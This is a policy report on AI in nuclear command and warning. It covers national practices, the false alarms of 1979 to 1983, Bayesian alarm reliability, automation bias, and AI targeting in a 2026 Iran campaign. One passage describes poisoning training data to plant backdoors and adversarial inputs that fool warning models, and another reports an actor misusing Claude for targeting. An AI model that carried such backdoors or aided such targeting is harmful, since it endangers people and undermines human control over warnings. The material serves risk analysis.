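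People with experience of government disagree about how far AI should go in nuclear command. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US official Chris McGuire argues that AI "has to be throughout our NC3 complex" because it will greatly improve detection and warning. He would reserve only the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, argues that there is little demand for AI in nuclear decisions, because armies want it for finding, striking and rechecking thousands of moving targets, while nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets chosen in advance. McGuire and Singer are partly discussing different uses, since a government could use AI heavily in warning and not at all in the decision to launch. Singer's argument is weaker for mobile missiles and for the adaptive planning that STRATCOM already does. Cotton's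 interest in tools for "time-sensitive scenarios" suggests that the command feels some of the pressure that Singer thinks is absent.

Even states that are enthusiastic about AI would probably adopt it slowly. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss*, Chris Adams, a manager at the defence contractor Northrop Grumman, compares replacing NC3 systems to crossing playground rings, where you take hold of the next ring before you let go of the last. On this approach, a new AI tool would run alongside an old system for some time before anyone depended on it.

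### Is work at the weapons laboratories a sign of AI in NC3?

Most of the AI companies' laboratory projects have a purpose other than NC3, although a report by Saltini and colleagues for the Institute for Security and Technology counts them as a sign that AI is entering it.

OpenAI's agreement with the U.S. national laboratories covers research. According to OODA Loop's *OpenAI partners with U.S. National Laboratories on scientific research, nuclear weapons security*, up to 15,000 scientists might get access to the company's reasoning models, and OpenAI planned to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Gizmodo reports that the laboratory described the aim as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and also listed finding new ways to treat disease among the tasks.

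Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, tested whether the company's models would give out sensitive nuclear information. In August 2025 the two began building a tool to detect people seeking knowledge of nuclear weapons for harmful ends. These projects address AI as a possible source of proliferation and do not involve using it in nuclear command. They may not last. Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology and that the Department of Energy, NNSA's parent department, was reviewing its contracts with the company.

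CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes AI integration into research workflows at the three weapons laboratories as "already underway", which does not support the institute's view. The laboratories are attractive places to train and use AI because they hold unusual scientific data and can simulate nuclear reactions, ageing materials and the effects of weapons.

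Cotton's 2025 statement gives better support for the institute's reading. In it, he listed national laboratories among STRATCOM's partners in prototypes and experiments for the next generation of NC3. The laboratories are therefore involved in nuclear command work, but nobody has shown publicly that the OpenAI or Anthropic projects are part of it. A contract that named an NC3 programme, or a certification of an AI component for nuclear use, would be much stronger evidence than the presence of a language model on a laboratory's computer.

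### Are the tools used in Iran moving towards nuclear missions?

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* similarly argues, based on government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, that the AI behind the American and Israeli strikes on Iran is now "coming to the nuclear arsenal".

Much of the case rests on the phrase "left of launch", which has two meanings. CSIS used it for AI tools in a state's own nuclear system that are used well before any launch decision. The New Republic uses it in the older, missile-defence sense of stopping an enemy's missile before it leaves the ground, by cyber attack, sabotage or air strike. The magazine traces this idea to a 2014 memo between the heads of the US Army and Navy and to a missile-defence review under the first Trump administration. These documents show a long-standing American interest in attacking missiles before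 launch, but not that anyone has put AI into American nuclear command.

The main contract in the article is a $200 million award from the US Air Force to Rhombus, which sells AI for predicting what adversaries will do. Stanley McChrystal, a retired general who advises the firm, has written that it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the American security agencies did. Rhombus reportedly also tracks North Korean missile launches for a government it has not named. The New Republic cites 25,000 correct predictions out of about 32,000 in 2023, or 78 per cent, and says this may not be good enough for starting a nuclear conflict. The figure means little without a list of the predictions. Someone who predicted every day that North Korea would not launch a missile would miss every launch but still be right far more than 78 per cent of the time.

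The article shows that the United States buys AI to watch other countries' forces, including their missiles, for intelligence and advance warning. The claim that tools from the Iran campaign are moving into the American nuclear arsenal is the magazine's inference.

Cotton's 2025 statement describes a more direct link between conventional and nuclear work. STRATCOM and seven other combatant commands were halfway through a two-year test of how to plan conventional and nuclear operations together. Joint planning could bring conventional targeting software into the same headquarters as nuclear planners. Cotton did not mention AI in that passage, so it shows only a possible route for AI into nuclear planning.

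### Russia

Russia has the best-known case of automation in nuclear command. The Soviet Union put the Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, into service in the mid-1980s, when its leaders feared that an American strike on Moscow could kill everyone with authority to order retaliation. Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from former Soviet officers and engineers.

In their account, the leadership activates the system during a crisis. Sensors then monitor Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions, such as flashes, tremors and radiation, while other equipment checks whether the General Staff can still communicate. If the sensors detect explosions and the links to the General Staff have failed, authority to launch passes to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew can fire command rockets, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads and broadcast launch orders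 to the surviving missiles. Soviet designers reportedly also considered a version without a crew, but the leadership rejected it.

As these officers describe it, Perimeter is rule-based automation with people at the last step. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, said in a newspaper interview that the system was still on combat duty. Outsiders do not know whether Russia has replaced the sensors or software since Soviet times, whether the crew still has the final say, or how often the system is active. There is no public evidence that it uses machine learning.

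Some former officers argue that Perimeter is stabilising, because a leader who trusts it can wait out an ambiguous warning instead of launching at once. This argument depends on very reliable sensors, since an accidental explosion combined with a communications failure would satisfy both conditions. The Soviet Union also lost much of the deterrent benefit by keeping Perimeter secret, because American leaders could not be deterred from a surprise attack by a system they had not heard of.

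The other Russian case is Poseidon, an underwater drone that Vladimir Putin unveiled in 2018. In October 2025 he announced a test in which a submarine released the drone and the drone's nuclear reactor started up. This is stronger evidence than a statement of intent, but it comes from a government that wants others to fear the weapon. The test does not show what "autonomous" means here. The drone might follow a programmed route and correct its course, as cruise missiles have done for decades, or it might recognise obstacles and pursuers and decide how to avoid them. It is also unclear whether Moscow could recall the drone after release.

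Academic work on Russia has not filled these gaps. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) examines how Russian ideas about deterrence, which emphasize coercion, ambiguity and early escalation, might affect how Russia designs and uses AI tools. Zatsepina says she makes no empirical claim about what Russia has put into operation.

### China

For several years the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military have described a move towards an "early warning counterstrike" posture, in which China would launch on warning of an attack instead of waiting for the first explosions. This requires satellites, radars and software that can process their data quickly, and China has little old equipment that the software would have to work with. These are good reasons to expect AI in Chinese attack warning, but they are not evidence that China already uses it there.

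Chinese policy documents don't show what China is doing with AI in NC3. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, found in October 2025 that neither American nor Chinese AI policy addressed the use of AI in NC3. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, does not mention military uses. RSIS asks whether the omission reflects inattention or a wish to keep rivals guessing. It also says that both countries have been exploring AI in NC3, but its evidence for China is a debate among Chinese experts about situational awareness, precision guidance and missile targeting.

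Singer, by contrast, cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which was for using AI in nuclear decisions. He adds that Chinese commanders want machines that tighten Beijing's control over operations, and that only the chairman of the Central Military Commission has the authority to launch.

The procurement study deserves some weight because it rests on documents rather than speculation about motives. How much weight depends on whether a nuclear project would have appeared among published requests, and China has obvious reasons to buy such things in secret. The category of projects for nuclear decisions is also narrow. It might exclude a contract for software that separates warheads from decoys on a radar screen, although the software's output could affect a nuclear decision.

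### France and the United Kingdom

Both governments have pledged to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but neither has published reliable details about AI in its nuclear warning, planning or communications.

Britain and France probably need software that speeds up the response to a nuclear attack less urgently than the United States or Russia do. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and France keeps most of its own there, so both can wait for proof of an attack and still retaliate. Saving three minutes matters less to a government that does not plan to launch within half an hour. However, the radar at Fylingdales in Yorkshire is part of the US missile-warning network, so a change in American warning software could affect what the British government learns about an attack, even if Britain never adopted such software itself.

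### India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea

The examples in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) do not support its broad claim that all nine nuclear-armed states are building and deploying AI systems that shorten the time between detection and decision.

Nazir and Imtiaz cite a February 2026 SIPRI analysis on the Indian navy's use of AI in the platform management systems of nuclear-capable warships. These systems normally control a ship's engines, electricity and damage repair, so AI there would be closer to maintenance than to command. Nazir and Imtiaz attribute a very similar list of Chinese projects to the same analysis, which is a reason to treat the details with care. They also mention Ghatak, an autonomous combat aircraft India is developing, but do not connect it to nuclear weapons.

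Pakistan has warned the UN General Assembly that AI in nuclear weapon systems could lead to miscalculation and accidents. Zamir Akram of Pakistan's Strategic Plans Division has complained that new technologies make conventional and nuclear forces harder to separate. These statements are consistent with restraint, but a country can warn about a technology while developing it. There is no reliable public information about what Pakistan has adopted.

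Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it publishes nothing about nuclear command. Its best-known AI tools, Lavender and Gospel, generated targets for conventional strikes in Gaza. They show that Israel can build such systems and is willing to rely on them in war, but inferring anything from them about its nuclear command would be guesswork.

Outsiders know least about North Korea. Under a law adopted in September 2022, it will launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system of its nuclear forces. The wording resembles descriptions of Russia's Perimeter system, but retaliation can be automatic without a machine. Kim Jong Un could order officers in advance to fire if they lose contact with him.

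## Can AI make warning of a nuclear attack more reliable?

AI could probably remove many of the minor false alarms that warning crews deal with every week. It is much harder to show that AI would improve the reliability of the rare alarms that reach a president. The best evidence comes from the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983, when different parts of the warning systems failed.

### What went wrong, and how people noticed

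On 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD's command post in Colorado showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Engineers had been testing software that simulated such an attack, and its output had somehow entered the live warning display. As designed, the system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a report included in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. Within about a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed something was wrong. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. Brown wrote that an emergency conference dismissed the warning less than six minutes after the first alarm.

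Ten fighters still took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Brown's timing may also make the system look better than it was. Another National Security Archive publication reports that NORAD concluded an "attack was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles.

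The alarms of the following summer came from a faulty chip worth 46 cents. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report by two US senators (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), explains that NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, so the messages appeared to report incoming missiles.

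At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's screen showed two missiles heading for the United States. The number soon jumped to 200, and SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. But officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different command posts had different numbers on their screens. NORAD's screens, which received their data by another route, never showed an attack.

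The fault returned on 6 June while engineers were trying to reproduce it. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another of Brown's reports to Carter, NORAD had by then installed a program to recognise the error, but the program did not catch it in time. Brown told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. He also worried that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

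Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a Soviet early-warning bunker south of Moscow when the satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this as a period of high political tension. According to RFE/RL, the satellite sensors had picked up sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds, which a computer program should have filtered out. Physics Today recounts that Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual.

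The popular story that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is doubtful. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022) warns that such stories drift from the facts as people retell them. Alarms were fairly common, and the Soviet Union had procedures for verifying them, so one officer's judgement would rarely have been decisive.

Petrov's argument about numbers would have failed in 1979, when the screens showed the kind of mass attack he expected at the start of a real war. It would also fail against a real attack with five missiles. The inconsistent patterns that showed the 1980 alarms were false were no help in 1983. In all three cases, however, people could check the warning against another working source of data, which showed no attack.

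American officials disagreed about how dangerous the 1979 and 1980 alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, because people had evaluated the data correctly at every step. GAO, Congress's audit office, told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that the outcome might have been worse if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or if US-Soviet relations had been tenser.

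One story from these years supports Sagan. Robert Gates, later defense secretary, recounted that Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, learned by telephone at three in the morning that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way, and then, in a second call, that the number was 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when he heard in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. He learned that the alarm was false only from this last call, after the second had seemed to confirm the attack. The Archive places the story in November 1979, although the hour also fits the alarm of 3 June 1980.

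### Would a learned system have helped?

In 1979, the satellite data were correct and the false data entered later in the system, so a better classifier on the satellites would have made no difference. A model given only the combined display might even have done worse than the officers, because its engineers would have had to train it on simulated attacks, and the display was showing one.

Ordinary engineering dealt with the causes of the American alarms. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) reports that NORAD spent $16 million on a separate test facility, so that engineers no longer tested software on the live system. NORAD also changed the format of its line checks and added software to compare each outgoing message with the data that went into it. Its officers got a screen showing what they were sending to everyone else, which they could not see before. A learned anomaly detector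 might have noticed the random 2s, but a fixed rule could also catch them and was easier to test.

The 1983 false alarm is the best case for machine learning in missile warning. The existing program mistook sunlight on clouds for missile exhaust, which is a pattern-recognition error. A learned filter might have done better if its training data had included sunlight at that angle, seen from that orbit. But the satellites were new, so the Soviet Union might not yet have had those examples.

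### How often would an alarm be right?

The reliability of an alarm depends on how rare attacks are as well as on how good the sensors are. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines the two:

P(attack, given an alarm) = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the prior probability of an attack on a given day, before anyone has seen an alarm. The letter d stands for the probability that the system detects an attack if there is one, and f for the probability of a false alarm on a day without an attack.

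The numbers in this example are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in a million per day, and a warning system detects 99.9 per cent of attacks and produces one false alarm per 100,000 days, or about one every 274 years. Over a million days, there would be on average one attack and ten false alarms. Only about one alarm in eleven, or 9 per cent, would therefore be real, even though the system almost never makes a mistake on any particular day.

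| Invented case | Chance of attack that day | Rate of false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 per 100,000 days | About 9% |
| Peacetime, with a better filter | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 per 1,000,000 days | About 50% |
| Crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 100,000 days | About 99% |
| Crisis, with more false alarms | 1 in 1,000 | 1 per 1,000 days | About 50% |

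A tenfold cut in false alarms is a large gain, and the kind that supporters of AI have in mind. Better detection does little to make an alarm more believable. Raising the detection rate from 99.9 to 100 per cent would leave every figure in the table the same after rounding. Better detection still matters for deterrence, because a state wants to know that it will notice an attack.

The invented rate of false alarms is also generous. Hart and Goldwater list four false alarms in 1979 and 1980 that led to an emergency conference of senior officers, roughly one every five months. One was caused by a spent rocket body falling out of orbit, and another by a Soviet training launch whose projected path could have ended in the United States. If the prior probability of an attack was one in a million per day, the chance that any such conference was about a real attack would have been well under one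 in a thousand.

The crisis figures are less trustworthy than the peacetime ones. The same alarm becomes 99 per cent reliable only if the chance of attack has risen to one in a thousand. If leaders wrongly believe that it has, they will be 99 per cent sure the alarm is real when the correct figure is 9 per cent. In 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, low tension between the superpowers made some people sceptical of the warning from the start. Chatham House describes distrust and uncertainty in 1983 as close to their highest ever. Officers who shared that mood thought an attack more likely before any alarm sounded, whether or not the danger justified it.

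A crisis can also raise the rate of false alarms. Both sides move forces, hold exercises, jam signals and probe each other's networks, so sensors pick up more unusual activity. If false alarms became a hundred times as common, the crisis figure would fall from 99 per cent back to 50. Testing a filter only in peacetime would not reveal this drop.

### Why independent sensors matter

The US system uses satellites and radars to check each other. If each has the error rates of the peacetime example and their errors are independent, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in ten billion days, so a joint alarm would be real about 99.99 per cent of the time. Requiring both to detect an attack would raise the chance of missing one from one in a thousand to about two in a thousand, because either could fail.

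Suppose engineers run both feeds through one model, or train two models on the same simulator, and as a result one in ten false alarms appears on both. Joint false alarms would occur once in a million days, as often as attacks, so a joint alarm would be real only about half the time. Officers would still see two confirmations, but the second would be much weaker evidence than they thought.

To keep a joint alarm 99 per cent reliable in peacetime, no more than about one false alarm in a thousand could appear on both sensors. No government could check this from experience, because each sensor would produce a false alarm only once every 274 years, too rarely for the records ever to show whether the shared fraction was one in ten or one in a thousand. Engineers would have to argue from the design that the two channels were independent, by showing that they used different data, different software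 and preferably different teams.

The 1979 alarm shows that a computer fed by independent sensors can still give a false warning. False data entered after the satellite and radar data had been combined, so NORAD's display appeared to show missiles that both kinds of sensor should have seen. Officers at SAC and the Pentagon could catch the error because some sensors also reported to them directly. Hart and Goldwater explain that the satellites and the newest coastal radars sent data to all four main command posts, while the other sensors reported only to NORAD. After June 1980, SAC began requiring the duty officer, under most conditions, to compare the direct data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers.

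A modern fusion model would sit close to where the false data entered in 1979. It could safely make the picture clearer if officers kept the direct feeds and looked at them. Removing those feeds as redundant would remove the check that worked in 1979.

### What could a model learn from?

A warning model needs examples to learn from, and almost none of the available ones resemble a real attack. Hart and Goldwater write that American satellites compared each heat source with signatures from earlier Soviet missiles. Those missiles were launched for tests and training, singly or in small groups, in peacetime, when nobody was trying to blind the satellites. A real attack might involve hundreds of missiles at once, on unusual paths, together with jamming and cyber attacks.

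Records of ordinary events, by contrast, are plentiful. In the eighteen months to June 1980, warning crews held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless detections and sensor adjustments. A program that always reported "no attack" would have been right in every case. High accuracy on historical data is therefore almost no evidence that a model can recognise an attack.

Engineers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but the mix of real and simulated data affects what the model's output means. If they train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, and it labels a new signal "99 per cent attack", that figure assumes that attacks are as common as harmless events. If only one signal in a million comes from an attack, the chance that this one does is about one in 10,000. An engineer can make this correction with Bayes' rule, but an officer who sees "99 per cent" on a screen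 probably can't.

Warning systems can also fail in unfamiliar conditions. In 1960, a new American warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and reported a missile attack, because nobody had given the system a rule for the moon. A learned model can fail in the same way when the data change, for example after a satellite moves to another orbit or a rival introduces a new missile. Mishra and Reiner note that narrow AI, which is built for one specific task, often needs retraining when its environment changes. The worst case is a model that gives a confident answer about something unlike anything in its training data. Engineers can add a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but the system could not simply discard every unfamiliar input, because a real attack would be unfamiliar too.

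Deliberate deception is worse than accidental error because an attacker can choose when it happens. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* describes two main methods. An attacker can poison the training data, which may plant a hidden weakness called a backdoor. An attacker can also give the trained model an adversarial example, which is an input designed to make it give the wrong answer. Either method could in principle make a warning system report an attack that isn't happening or miss a real one.

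It is uncertain how easily an attacker could fool a missile-warning model with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model err. Researchers have produced most of them by changing digital images, where they control every pixel. Controlling what an infrared satellite detects of a burning rocket from thousands of kilometres away is much harder, so tampering with the data or software may be more practical. But the false-alarm rate in Bayes' rule covers only accidental alarms. An attacker who wanted a victim to believe a false alarm would send it in a crisis, when the higher prior probability of an attack makes alarms look most reliable. A model shared between satellites and radars would also let the attacker fool both at once.

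Opaque outputs make all these problems harder to catch. In June 1980, officers could see that the numbers kept changing and that the sensor indicators were blank. A neural network that turned the same data into one score would have hidden the evidence they used. Some techniques show which parts of an input most influenced a model, but a highlighted patch of an infrared image does not establish that the model interpreted it correctly.

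### Do people check what the machine tells them?

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 led Brown to trust what he called human safeguards. These depend on people being willing to doubt the computer. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt, could weaken these safeguards even if the formal rules stay the same.

Experiments show that the bias can be large. In 1999, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues gave students a simulated flying task, some with a computer aid that was usually right and others without one. All the students had gauges that were always right, and the experimenters told them so. Students with the aid noticed about 59 per cent of the problems it missed, compared with about 97 per cent for those without it. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed the recommendation about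 65 per cent of the time.

How much a human in the loop helps depends partly on how many false alarms that person rejects. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning officer behaved like those students, rejecting only 35 per cent of false alarms while accepting every real one. In the peacetime example, the officer's approval would raise the chance that an alarm was real from 9 to about 13 per cent. If the officer instead rejected 95 per cent of false alarms, approval would raise it to about 67 per cent.

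Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn later tested how people use advice in a task closer to national security. In their experiment, published in 2024, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft with or without advice from a human analyst or an AI tool. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the pattern holds for military staff, a short introductory course might make them trust a tool too much.

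Neither study shows how a trained missile-warning crew would behave. The participants were students and members of the public with little at stake, whereas officers practise for this one task for years. Officers in 1979 and 1980, like Petrov in 1983, distrusted their computers when they had reason to, but they had often seen the computers be wrong. Operators of a new tool that had been right for ten years would have much less reason to doubt it, and less practice at doing so.

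In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) expects automation bias to be strongest under the time pressure, ambiguity and stress of a crisis. His opinion carries some weight because he is a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on military AI, but he offers no measurements. The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing operators and AI tools together under realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure, which could show whether he is right. The most useful measure would be how often crews reject a high-confidence false alarm when the raw data contradict it.

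Too little trust in a warning system is also dangerous. Brown feared that people would ignore a real alarm, the opposite of automation bias, and frequent false alarms make that more likely. After the 1979 alarm, the State Department adviser Marshal Shulman complained of "complacency" about handling false alerts. Part of the case for using AI is that fewer false alarms would give crews less reason to be complacent.

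### When would AI help?

The strongest argument for AI is that a better classifier could reduce both false alarms and missed launches, because it would distinguish missiles from sunlight and fires more accurately. In 1979, American crews held 78 conferences to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, or about three every two weeks, in addition to 1,544 routine conferences. Hart and Goldwater explain that the sensors must be sensitive enough to detect every launch without overwhelming the crews with irrelevant detections. Changing the alarm threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

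*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) gives examples of how AI might make warning more reliable. In 2024, the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that would use an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. Other tools could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles or look for odd readings that point to a faulty sensor. These are proposals and projects under development, and the paper gives no measured reduction in false alarms.

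Software that looks for faulty equipment is probably the most promising of these. Hardware faults and ordinary noise are common enough to provide real training data, so the model would not have to learn what a nuclear attack looks like. It could also find the source of a false warning faster. On 3 June 1980, crews decided within minutes that a warning was false, but the emergency lasted about half an hour while they looked for the source. Hart and Goldwater worried that such confusion might leave a crew unable to handle a real attack that followed a burst of bad data. A tool that quickly traced the bad data to one device would have let everyone return to watching the sensors.

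Agahi points out that even a perfect missile detector would not settle what a launch means. The Soviet training launch of March 1980, for example, was real, and the problem was interpreting it. Software can estimate where a missile will land, but whether a launch is a test, an accident or the start of a war depends partly on politics, and there is little data from which a model could learn that.

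AI would therefore help most as a filter for common, well-recorded kinds of noise, while people still receive the raw satellite and radar data by separate routes. The satellite and radar models should share as little data and code as possible, and any display that combines their outputs should show when they disagree. If a filter removed nine in ten of the possible threats that crews evaluated in 1979, crews would face about eight a year and lose most of their practice at telling false alarms from real ones. They would need regular drills in which the AI gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

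Before anyone relied on such a filter, it could run for several years alongside the existing software without affecting alerts. Engineers would count the false alarms it removed and, more importantly, check whether it had discarded any genuine test launch or space launch. This trial could show that the filter handles everyday noise well, but not how it would perform during an attack. For an attack, which is the case that matters most, the claim that AI makes warning more reliable would still rest on simulation and engineering judgement.

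## Where is AI used in conventional operations, and how do these touch nuclear forces?

Armed forces use AI far more in conventional war than in nuclear command, and the United States used it on a large scale against Iran in 2026. These tools can affect nuclear forces in two ways. They change what leaders learn about a war and how quickly, and they help choose targets, some of which may also serve an opponent's nuclear forces.

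### Sense, make sense, act

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and weapons of all the armed services, so that an Air Force radar could guide a Navy missile. The version that includes allies is Combined JADC2, or CJADC2. The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) divides commanders' work into three functions. To "sense" is to collect and combine data from satellites, aircraft, ships and other sources. To "make sense" is to work out what is happening and what the enemy intends. To "act" is to decide and get the decision to the units that will carry it out.

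Much of this is still a plan. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes CJADC2 as a concept rather than a system. CJADC2 is meant to end "swivel chair" analysis, in which someone reads data from one system and types it into another. Six years into the effort, GAO found that the services worked largely in isolation, had no agreed way to measure progress, and were kept from sharing data by classification rules.

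In the "sense" step, AI sorts sensor data. Vision models pick out vehicles and buildings in images, and other software matches reports from different sensors so that a truck sighted three times is counted only once.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) places AI mainly in the "make sense" step. A target-proposing tool compares sensor data with a database of known sites, scores each candidate and may suggest a weapon for it. Planning software can compare several courses of action and estimate the time, fuel and ammunition each would need. Staff officers have always done both jobs, but more slowly and for fewer options.

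In the "act" step, software distributes orders and steers uncrewed vehicles. Fujimoto and Benz note that defence contractors already offer tools that assign tasks to drones automatically. Onboard software can also keep a drone working after jamming cuts the link to its operator.

In its JADC2 strategy, the Pentagon expects AI to create a need for "predetermined, pre-approved, event-driven, bundled authorities", or permission that commanders give in advance to act when a certain event occurs. A unit might, for example, have standing permission to strike any enemy command post that starts transmitting. If one of those posts also serves nuclear forces, the senior officer who might have spotted the danger has already approved the strike without seeing the target.

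### What the Iran campaign shows

The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. The first-day rate was about one target every 86 seconds.

American officers have publicly confirmed that AI helped. Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East. DefenseScoop quotes him saying that AI tools could cut some processes from hours or even days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) cites a Centcom spokesman who said that AI was used to screen incoming data first and that human analysts handled verification.

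Neither officer named a product, but Manson's unnamed sources identified the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that draws on more than 150 data sources, and said it used Anthropic's language model Claude. Less is publicly known about the use of AI in planning. GovCIO Media's *Iran Strikes Showcase American AI, Drone and Cyber Advances* quotes Cooper praising the "speed and scale of AI war planning", but no public account explains how the software compared plans or what share of the targets it proposed.

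AI also sped up warnings to aircrews. In HeliOps' *AFSOC chief says AI tool a success during Epic Fury*, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who commands Air Force special operations, says staff used AI to get top-secret intelligence about Iranian threats to the crews of Reaper drones and other aircraft. Human operators would have needed 20 to 30 minutes, while the Washington Institute puts the time with AI at two or three seconds. Part of the job was lowering the material's classification so that crews could receive it, and Conley put people "on the loop", where they supervise the process without handling every step. This use of AI probably saved aircraft, but it also meant that software was helping to decide what information reached whom.

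The gravest known failure came on the first day, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The fullest account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which relies on unnamed officials because the Pentagon has not released its investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound, and the target database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base by 2017. One analyst noticed changes to the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database.

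Maven processed the outdated record and listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists that once took hours by then took several minutes. Some Centcom staff reportedly expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, though nobody could explain why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The software may have worked as designed while its users wrongly believed it checked for stale intelligence. The Pentagon had also cut Centcom's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from that team reviewed the site.

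O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports the views of former officials who think the problem goes beyond one strike. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, says that civilian deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI which merely copies existing practice will make the same errors faster. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, argues that military leaders have confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. This matters for entanglement too, because a staff that has run out of obvious targets but still has a tool for proposing targets quickly will consider more doubtful ones.

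Iran's side had access to similar technology. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that, according to Anthropic, an Iran-linked actor used Claude to try to target US naval forces.

A mistaken strike in Iran could not hit Iranian nuclear weapons, because Iran has none. The campaign is good evidence of how fast AI-assisted targeting can run and how an old error can get through it, but the consequences of the same error against a nuclear-armed opponent have to be inferred from how such states arrange their forces.

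### How conventional and nuclear forces overlap

In 2018 the nuclear policy scholar James Acton argued in *Escalation through Entanglement* that the vulnerability of command-and-control systems raises the risk of inadvertent nuclear war. Drawing on his article, SIPRI explains that AI outside nuclear command still matters because conventional and nuclear forces may share delivery vehicles, command links or support systems. An attacker may hit one of these for purely conventional reasons and also weaken the opponent's nuclear forces, leaving the opponent to guess the reason for the attack.

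**Satellites and command links.** American early-warning satellites detect both conventional and nuclear missiles, and their data can trigger missile defences. An enemy firing conventional missiles at a US base would therefore have a reason to blind the satellites first. But the same satellites provide the first warning in Blair's timetable for a Russian nuclear attack, so Washington could mistake an attempt to get missiles past one base's defences for preparation for a nuclear strike on the whole country. SIPRI gives the example of an AI-assisted cyber attack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear forces. The victim responds as if someone had attacked its nuclear deterrent.

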